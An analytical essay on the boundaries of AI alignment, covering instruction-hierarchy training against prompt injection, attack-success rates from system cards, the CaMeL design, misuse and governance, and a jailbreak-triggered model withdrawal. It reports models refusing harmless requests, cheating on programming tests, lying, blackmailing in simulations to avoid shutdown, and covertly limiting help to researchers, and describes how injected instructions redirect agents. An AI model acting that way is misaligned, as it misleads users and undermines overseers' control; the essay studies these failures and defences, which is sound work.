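- For compatible instructions, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained the chatbot to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.
- For conflicting instructions, they trained the chatbot to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. If the developer wants a list of the verbs in a text and the text contains an order to do something else, the right answer lists the verbs in that order.
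- For web pages, they trained a second model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it for misleading the chatbot. They then trained the chatbot to give its original answer regardless.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way without them. Robustness improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% against attacks the researchers had left out of the training examples, which were jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through any tool except the browser. The model had therefore learned something more general than its examples. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

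The trained model refused more harmless requests on two test sets, one of permitted questions about its instructions and one of innocent requests worded like known jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both sets to be borderline and expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use. They also trained the model to ignore every instruction on a web page, although their example of a compatible instruction is a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score.

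### The chain of command

OpenAI now calls its ranking a *chain of command* and publishes it in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists six levels of authority:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and its messages to the model |
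| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override, such as not swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, and the model's own earlier messages |

Text at the bottom level has authority only if somebody at a higher level delegates it. If Anna writes "follow the instructions in Bob's e-mail", those instructions carry her authority. Published training methods may not yet cover so many levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models on five levels, reports that earlier published methods cover only three or four.

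Ranking the sources is not enough by itself. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, state the ranking as a rule. Begin with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. If source *i* allows the responses Cᵢ, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so under the rule the model refuses the user. But the model can both write the summary Anna asked for and forward her inbox as the stranger asked, and the rule, read literally, would have it do both. The Model Spec avoids this by giving the e-mail no authority, and Wallace and colleagues avoid it by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. Either way, the model has to know what Anna would want as well as where she ranks.

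OpenAI also sorts the risks of its models into three categories. "Misaligned goals" includes obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website, and deleting every file when the user asked for a tidier desktop. "Execution errors" includes giving inaccurate information, and "harmful instructions" includes helping a user commit violence. So OpenAI puts prompt injection with alignment, and hallucination and misuse in the other two categories. The first category is loose, though, because it also covers misunderstanding the task, which Christiano would call a mistake.

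OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This closely resembles goal misgeneralisation.

### Do models follow the ranking?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on nine tasks with 3,538 examples. Each task came in three forms: one plain message, messages of different ranks that agreed, and messages of different ranks that conflicted. GPT-4o scored 91.9 on the plain version, 91.0 when the messages agreed and 70.0 when they conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0, and the best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored only 47.8 under conflict. Zhang and colleagues thought GPT-4o's lead probably reflected OpenAI's training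 on the hierarchy, but GPT-4o's score still fell from 94.0 to 62.5 when an attacker's instruction appeared in a tool's output.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that these tool tasks are limited because the test supplies a finished tool call and its result. A real agent chooses its own tools and acts on the results.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the ranking of instructions when there is no attacker. They gave six models harmless tasks with conflicting requirements about form, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. With only one of these requirements, the models complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models followed only the higher-ranked one 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Adding a sentence saying that the system message's rule always applied helped,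 but the best result was 63.8%.

Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. The models also favored certain kinds of requirement, whichever source asked for them, and seldom mentioned the conflict. These models are now old, but the result still matters for whether this is an alignment problem, because nobody was trying to deceive them.

Guo and colleagues tried to train models more thoroughly to follow the ranking. They noticed that a model may fail a test of conflicting instructions because it can't do the underlying task, so they chose tasks that are easy on their own, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a password secret. A short program could grade each one. During training, a second model wrote the lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of the chatbot and revised it to be more misleading. Some tasks penalised needless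 refusal, such as refusing to reveal a password that the developer had said was not confidential.

| Measure for GPT-5-Mini | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
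| Score for response style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The 127 paid attackers could refine their attempts, so their results are more informative than the perfect score on the internal test, which used a fixed set of attacks. A second model that checked the answers cut the attackers' success further, to 7.1%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished chatbot, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily. Without the tasks against needless refusal, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

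Developers also report attack rates in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards are the most detailed. For its browser assistant, Anthropic published figures with and without safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reported the rates for Opus 4.6 and later those for Opus 4.8. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report the results of tests by Gray Swan, a security firm.

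| Model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Browser | Many techniques combined | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing code | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
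| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser | 1 | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The rows don't form a single trend. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.5 in the browser, probably because the later test was harder. VentureBeat reports that newer models did better than older ones on that test. Most of Opus 4.8's protection came from the safeguards, just as most of the protection against jailbreaks comes from classifiers.

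Prompt injection against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some targets therefore seem to resist almost any attack while others eventually fail, and a real attacker can look for the weaker ones.

The zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 is an achievement, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successful attacks in a test of that size. Attackers will also try methods that the test doesn't include. OpenAI's published evidence is more limited. VentureBeat found that the GPT-5.5 card covers prompt injection in one section, on known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and other services.

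### Assuming the model will be fooled

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) says the current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. David C relays a simple version of this from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes text from somebody should drop to that person's privileges. Under this rule, Anna's assistant could no longer open her other mail or send any after reading the stranger's message. That would protect her, but most of the work she wants from it combines other people's messages with her own files.

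CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, gives up less. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's latest e-mail:

1. The planning model sees Anna's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches Bob's message, extracts the address, fetches the minutes and sends them.
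2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to extract the address, it passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might, for example, block any attempt to send Anna's files to an address that came from an outsider.

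An instruction hidden in Bob's message reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program. It can still change the value the model returns, for example by substituting another address. The two-model design alone wouldn't prevent this, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and the policy. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, while performing comparably on the tasks.

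The guarantee covers only actions, so Anna can still read something false. If she asks for a summary, a hostile message can make the quarantined model write a false one, and no policy will block it because the system isn't sending anything. Somebody also has to write the policies and get them right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow, even though CaMeL uses a restricted form of the language.

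| Approach | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Nothing, though attacks succeed less often | Some harmless requests refused, slightly weaker chat | New attacks and persistent attackers |
| Lowering the model's privileges | Outsiders can't use tools that they couldn't use themselves | Most tasks that mix outsiders' text with private tools | False summaries |
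| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't change the plan, and data moves only as the policy allows | Tasks whose steps depend on what the model reads; the work of writing policies | False summaries, bad policies, faults in the interpreter |

### Loyalty and its limits

By the adversary test, prompt injection is a security problem, and both David C and Rescorla treat it as one. Rescorla separates safety from security by whether the input is malicious, though he adds that the line can blur, as it does here. Suppose a colleague writes to Anna, "please send this to the whole team", and her assistant does so before she has read the message. This was not an attack, but the assistant made the same error as with the stranger. The models that Geng and colleagues tested made a similar error when they followed the user's rule over the developer's.

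This error is an alignment problem even in Christiano's narrow sense, because an assistant can't try to do what its operator wants without knowing who its operator is. An assistant that acts on any instruction it reads isn't consistently trying to do what Anna wants, even if it serves her well while she is the only one writing to it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) likewise treats prompt injection as a special case of failing to follow the ranking, in which the model mistakes untrusted text for an active instruction.

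In the simple case, the model's input already marks the stranger's message as the result of a tool, so the assistant isn't like a decent person who falls for a forged letter. The training by Guo and colleagues used passwords and words like "kiwi", yet GPT-5-Mini's score on the internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%, which suggests that the ability was largely there already. Under the elicitation test, extra training that brings out an existing ability is evidence that the earlier failures were misalignment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training that creates a new ability would produce the same scores.

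Guaranteeing security against attackers is a different requirement from loyalty. A secretary who is entirely loyal to Anna may still be fooled by a good enough forgery, and banks call back before moving large sums even when they trust their clerks. So a success rate of 0.5% for skilled attackers doesn't show that a model is misaligned. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the planning model's loyalty at all. That model never sees the stranger's message, so the design would protect Anna's inbox equally well even if the model would readily obey the stranger.

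The security design can't solve the whole problem, though, because some legitimate instructions arrive by e-mail. If Anna's manager e-mails asking for a contract by noon, her assistant may be right to send it. The labels in CaMeL would record that the request came from the manager, but somebody still has to judge whether Anna would want the contract sent.

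## Is misuse a matter for governance alone?

An assistant that forwards its user's inbox to a stranger obeys the wrong person, but a chatbot that writes a swindler's letter to pensioners obeys its own user. If alignment means trying to do what the person using it wants, a model that helps a criminal is aligned. Similarly, if a burglar uses a hired van to carry stolen goods, we don't call the van defective. We expect the hire company to check his licence, householders to lock their doors and the police to catch him. On this argument, the fault in misuse lies with the person and the rules around him, so misuse belongs under governance.

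But a language model, unlike a van, can sometimes tell a burglar from a plumber. A driver who hears his passenger plan a burglary and takes him there anyway is an accomplice. So the comparison holds only when the model can't tell what its user is doing. It also assumes that the user is the only person whose wishes count.

### What the model never sees

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people are using it. This was a stronger claim than they had made a few months earlier in their essay with Lazar on jailbreaks and content moderation.

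Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into giving away passwords or money. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link, as honest colleagues do every day. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The attacker needs no jailbreak, so even perfect refusal training wouldn't stop him.

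Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in biological weapons and disinformation. A would-be bioterrorist can find the basic information online and needs help mainly with obtaining materials and growing cells, and requests for that help look like ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and then add misleading context. They therefore wanted defences against misuse mainly at the places where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses for phishing.

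They allowed some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nude images, because that hinders honest users far less than refusing all emails would. The correction makes the argument more useful, because it shifts the question from what a model can determine to how much honest use a developer would have to give up.

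Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. He thought blanket statements for or against either approach were unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said that refusal training is not useless.

The phishing example also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Some phishing emails are clearly malicious from their text alone. Rescorla reproduces prompts that can get a model to write one telling its reader to email her credit card details to get concert tickets. Narayanan and Kapoor's example assumes that the model only writes the email. An AI agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the page behind the link and collects the passwords has evidence of the whole fraud. An attacker can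 split the job between several models so that each has little of that evidence, but that takes more work.

Rescorla reaches a similar recommendation from computer security, where the usual question is what a determined attacker can do. He thinks trained refusals and filters are modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but sophisticated users can get around them or switch to a model they run themselves. He concludes that preventing misuse by such users is impractical, and that policy has to deal with the harm at a later stage.

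The two arguments would fail under different conditions. Rescorla's objection would lose most of its force for hosted models if nobody could jailbreak them, but a model would still write the phishing email. A model that could see everything its user was doing would have the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say it lacks, though a skilled attacker could still persuade it to help. Neither argument shows that a model behaves well when it recognises a crime and helps with it.

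Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model sure never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, which they considered absurd. In June 2026 Anthropic came close to this with Claude Fable 5, which passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model. In a later post on those safeguards, Anthropic said it had known they would block many legitimate biologists, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that such strict safeguards would block legitimate work, but a developer was willing to use them anyway, at least for a while.

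### Aligned with whom?

Excluding misuse from alignment works only if the user is the sole principal. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests also has wishes about what the model does, and the model goes against those wishes when it helps a criminal. In its launch post for Fable 5, for example, Anthropic listed cooperation with a user's misuse, along with deception, among the misaligned behaviours it tests for.

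The elicitation test from the Codex paper separates two kinds of misuse when we apply it to what the developer wants. A model that gives bomb instructions to someone who says he wants to blow up a school is misaligned with its developer, because it could have refused and could tell that the developer wanted it to. A model that writes the email about the urgent deadline couldn't tell it from an honest one, so it isn't misaligned with anybody, although the harm may be just as real.

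The developer's wishes aren't a sufficient standard either. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would recognise requests about building advanced language models and limit its help without telling the user. AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). A model that followed the original policy was aligned with its developer, but it deceived its user about how hard it was trying.

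Society may be a principal too, since the pensioners have an interest in what the swindler's chatbot does. But it is hard to say who speaks for society. Reuters (2026) reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The customer was an elected government, and Anthropic treated the uses it wanted as misuse. Rescorla mentions Chinese models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Their developers may see this as a sensible restriction, but historians see it as censorship.

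Doing what the user asked doesn't show that a model is aligned unless only the user's wishes count. Few developers now build chatbots on that basis.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Both products used the same underlying model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic expected the two to be about equally aligned because they shared a model. The safeguards made Fable 5 fit for the public, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

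Testers in a competition had spent more than 1,000 hours on those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Politico reported that Amazon raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Financial Express's *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order included Anthropic's foreign staff and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched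 off both models for everyone.

Accounts of the hours before the order differ. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told *Fortune* that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. Anthropic said the technique was essentially a request to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified recalling a product, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models. More than 80 cybersecurity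 executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

Anthropic's longer account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company was testing its own product during a dispute, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Its tests assessed what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

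Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said the researchers found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

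Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that Fable 5 could still find the same vulnerabilities with the classifier in place, and that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. Blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's evidence, could find those vulnerabilities too. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer from it.

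### Three names for one event

The people involved described the event in three ways, and each description implied a different remedy.

| Name | Who treated it that way | What had gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anthropic, in its first statement | A user had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards | Block the technique and watch for others |
| Security flaw | Anthropic, working with Amazon and other companies | A product had a weakness | Private reports, a severity rating, a repair and a retest |
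| Export matter | The Department of Commerce | Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Licences for foreign users |

Calling the event a jailbreak made it sound routine, since Anthropic had said at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. The label "security flaw" also led to a response modelled on the practices of software companies. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill and effort it needs, and how easily people can find out about it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

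The government's main concern was who the attacker might be, and none of the four scores depends on that. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Reuters. He relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the rules don't control remote access.

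The government's order controlled who used the models more than what they could ask them. The jailbreak can't fully explain the order, because it also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, but fear of foreign users was. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, to US organisations that the government had approved, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable to everyone.

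It is unclear how much evidence there was of foreign use. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, but did not report what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from China and that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order had not needed review by other departments.

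When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Here the principal is a government. The changes Anthropic has described are to a classifier and to the company's commitments to officials, and neither alters what the model is trying to do.

### Deciding who gets access

By late 2026 developers and governments were using three main kinds of governance against misuse: vetting users, monitoring accounts and imposing legal duties.

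Vetted access answers part of the phishing argument. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, but a company that has checked its customer has a fair idea of who is asking. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives approved defenders cybersecurity abilities that it withholds from the public. It planned a similar programme for biologists, who would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. Vetting doesn't protect against a dishonest employee of an approved company, and it is hard to extend to a mass market, as Anthropic found when it had to identify its foreign users.

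Monitoring works on accounts instead of single requests. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it far easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can take time over hundreds of requests from one account and may already have the finished attack as evidence of intent. For monitoring, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of business customers, be retained for 30 days. It admitted that the policy hurt its relations with customers. Attackers can make monitoring harder by spreading their requests over many accounts and mixing in innocent ones. Rescorla reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of using similar methods to copy its models. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring works.

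Legal duties are the least settled. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't take part, so the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he noted that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity to the government. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

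Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all of them. Even Anthropic, the company concerned, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to write the process into law. Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed a more modest requirement that anyone who hosts a model monitor and report misuse.

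These tools govern access, but some of them also rely on the model. A developer can offer vetted defenders a more permissive version of its model only because another version refuses the same requests from everyone else. Those refusals come partly from training and partly from classifiers. If misuse were a matter for governance alone, a developer could skip the refusal training and rely on classifiers, account checks and the law. Anthropic kept the training along with the other safeguards because it expects each to fail sometimes.

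### When the weights are public

Every tool in the last section depends on the developer running the model. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. These users can leave out the developer's filters, and no company sees their requests or has an account to monitor or close.

Someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama, and Rescorla adds that current models lose hardly any ability in the process. People have already published uncensored versions of popular open models. Such a model does whatever its new operator wants, so it may be better aligned in the narrow sense than it was before, although with someone its developer never chose.

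Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Even if a published model's refusals hold today, somebody may later find a better way to remove them.

Open models reduce what an order like the one of 12 June can achieve. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, was among the models that could repeat the Amazon result. A foreign intelligence service that wanted only that ability did not need Fable 5. It might still have wanted Fable 5's abilities beyond those in the Amazon report, because the best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open, have historically lagged by about six months to a year, though some tests showed recent ones as competitive. He says strict control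 of closed models makes well-funded attackers buy their own computers and accept slightly older abilities.

The main decision about an open model therefore comes before its release, and it depends on what the model adds to those already available. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate images. The first finding may no longer hold. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that AI models had become very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that attackers might keep the advantage for some time.

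After a model is released, the remaining defences are with the people targeted. An email scanner, for example, works equally well whether a phishing email came from an open model, a closed one or a person. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that such defences burden the rest of society, which has to learn not to trust realistic photographs, for instance, and that the law has no way to make developers compensate for this.

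## Did the exclusions make alignment look closer to solved?

A verdict on alignment can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a company gives the same 1,000 tests to two versions of a chatbot released a year apart.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 300 | 90 failed | 45 failed |
| Jailbreak attempts | 200 | 60 failed | 30 failed |
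| Plain requests for harmful help | 200 | 40 failed | 20 failed |
| Chances to deceive the developer or exceed its permissions | 300 | 6 failed | 12 failed |
| All four kinds together | 1,000 | 80.4% passed | 89.3% passed |
| The last kind alone | 300 | 98% passed | 96% passed |

In the broad sense of alignment, all four kinds of test count, and the company has made good progress. If hallucination belongs under capability, jailbreaks under security and misuse under governance, only the remaining kind counts. The old version then scores 98% and looks nearly aligned, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The new version scores 96%, so on this reading alignment has got worse.

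Excluding common failures raises the score but doesn't necessarily make progress look faster. Changing which failures count between two measurements would mislead people. If the company compared the old version's broad score of 80.4% with the new version's narrow score of 96%, it would claim a gain of 15.6 points, when the broad score rose by 8.9 points and the narrow score fell by 2. To show that reclassification produced today's optimism, we would have to find people who counted these failures and later stopped, or who would stop being optimistic if the failures were counted again.

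### Where developers put each failure

System cards give some idea of where developers draw the boundary, because they usually assess alignment in one chapter and other risks elsewhere.

Anthropic has changed what it assesses under alignment, which now includes hallucination. In November 2025 it reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on factual questions and false premises in a chapter called "Honesty", separate from the alignment assessment. By April 2026 its alignment assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, covered honesty and hallucination, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's system card.

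Anthropic counts misuse both as an alignment problem and as a separate one. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) lists "cooperation with misuse" and "misleading users" among the measures in its alignment audit, but covers malicious use and prompt injection in a separate chapter. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports on jailbreaks with its cybersecurity safeguards and on prompt injection under "agentic safety".

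OpenAI seems to separate them more sharply. Judging by the section numbers in thezvi's commentary *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI's card for that model covers disallowed content in section 3, jailbreaks in section 4 and alignment in section 7. Its Model Spec, however, puts prompt injection among "misaligned goals".

| Failure | Who files it with alignment | Who files it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Anthropic, for Mythos Preview | Anthropic, for Opus 4.5 (honesty); OpenAI's Model Spec (execution errors); Bengio and colleagues (limits of ability) |
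| Jailbreaks | None of them | Anthropic, for Opus 5.5 (cybersecurity safeguards); OpenAI, for GPT-5.5 (a section of its own) |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic (agentic safety) |
| Misuse | Anthropic, in its alignment audit | Anthropic again (agentic safety); OpenAI's Model Spec (harmful instructions); Bengio and colleagues (malicious use) |

Chapter headings are weak evidence of what a company thinks alignment is, because a card probably also follows the company's organisation chart, with each team writing up its own tests. Even so, the table doesn't show failures generally being moved out of alignment. Jailbreaks are the only one of the four failures that no company in the table files under alignment.

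*Alignment*, an unsigned compilation of executives' statements, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI described five layers of safety in October 2025, with value alignment at the core and goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety around it. Hallucination would presumably belong to reliability and jailbreaks to adversarial robustness. The compilation is a poor source, but if it is right, putting these problems outside value alignment didn't make Pachocki complacent, because he also called value alignment "definitively not solved".

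### What Leike's score counts

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". By then he thought an internal memo he had written early in 2025 had aged badly. He had written it because the newest models, which developers had trained with much more reinforcement learning than before, made him nervous. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, o3 lied a lot, and most of the new models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down.

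His main evidence is automated auditing, which works in three steps:

1. The researchers give an auditing agent, itself a language model, a scenario to investigate.
2. The agent plays out the scenario with the model under test and tries to get it to misbehave.
3. A third model reads the transcript and judges the behaviour.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5. He called the audit very imperfect but the best measure of alignment to date.

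One of his two sample scenarios threatens the model with shutdown unless it harms people, which Christiano would recognise as a test of motives. In the other, the model is a shopping assistant on the dark web, which tests misuse because the danger lies in the model doing what it is asked. So the score behind the best-documented optimistic claim already includes misuse, one of the three failures it supposedly leaves out.

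In the summer of 2025, Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models. It found none that was "egregiously misaligned" and wasn't acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. Leaving out those two categories would have made the summary much more reassuring, so the choice of what to count as alignment did matter here, and Anthropic chose the less flattering option. o3 did best on misuse and sycophancy but was the model that Leike remembered for lying, so which model looks best aligned depends on which failures one counts.

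In July 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the audit and that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested.

The audit leaves out Opus 4.5's resistance to prompt injection and its factual accuracy, which Anthropic measured in other chapters. Someone who counted failures in both as alignment failures would have thought the problem far from solved, given how the model did against persistent attackers and on SimpleQA. But Leike's claim was mainly about improvement, and nothing in his account suggests that the audit dropped either item between May and November. Its results could improve only because the models behaved better on its scenarios or had learned to recognise a test.

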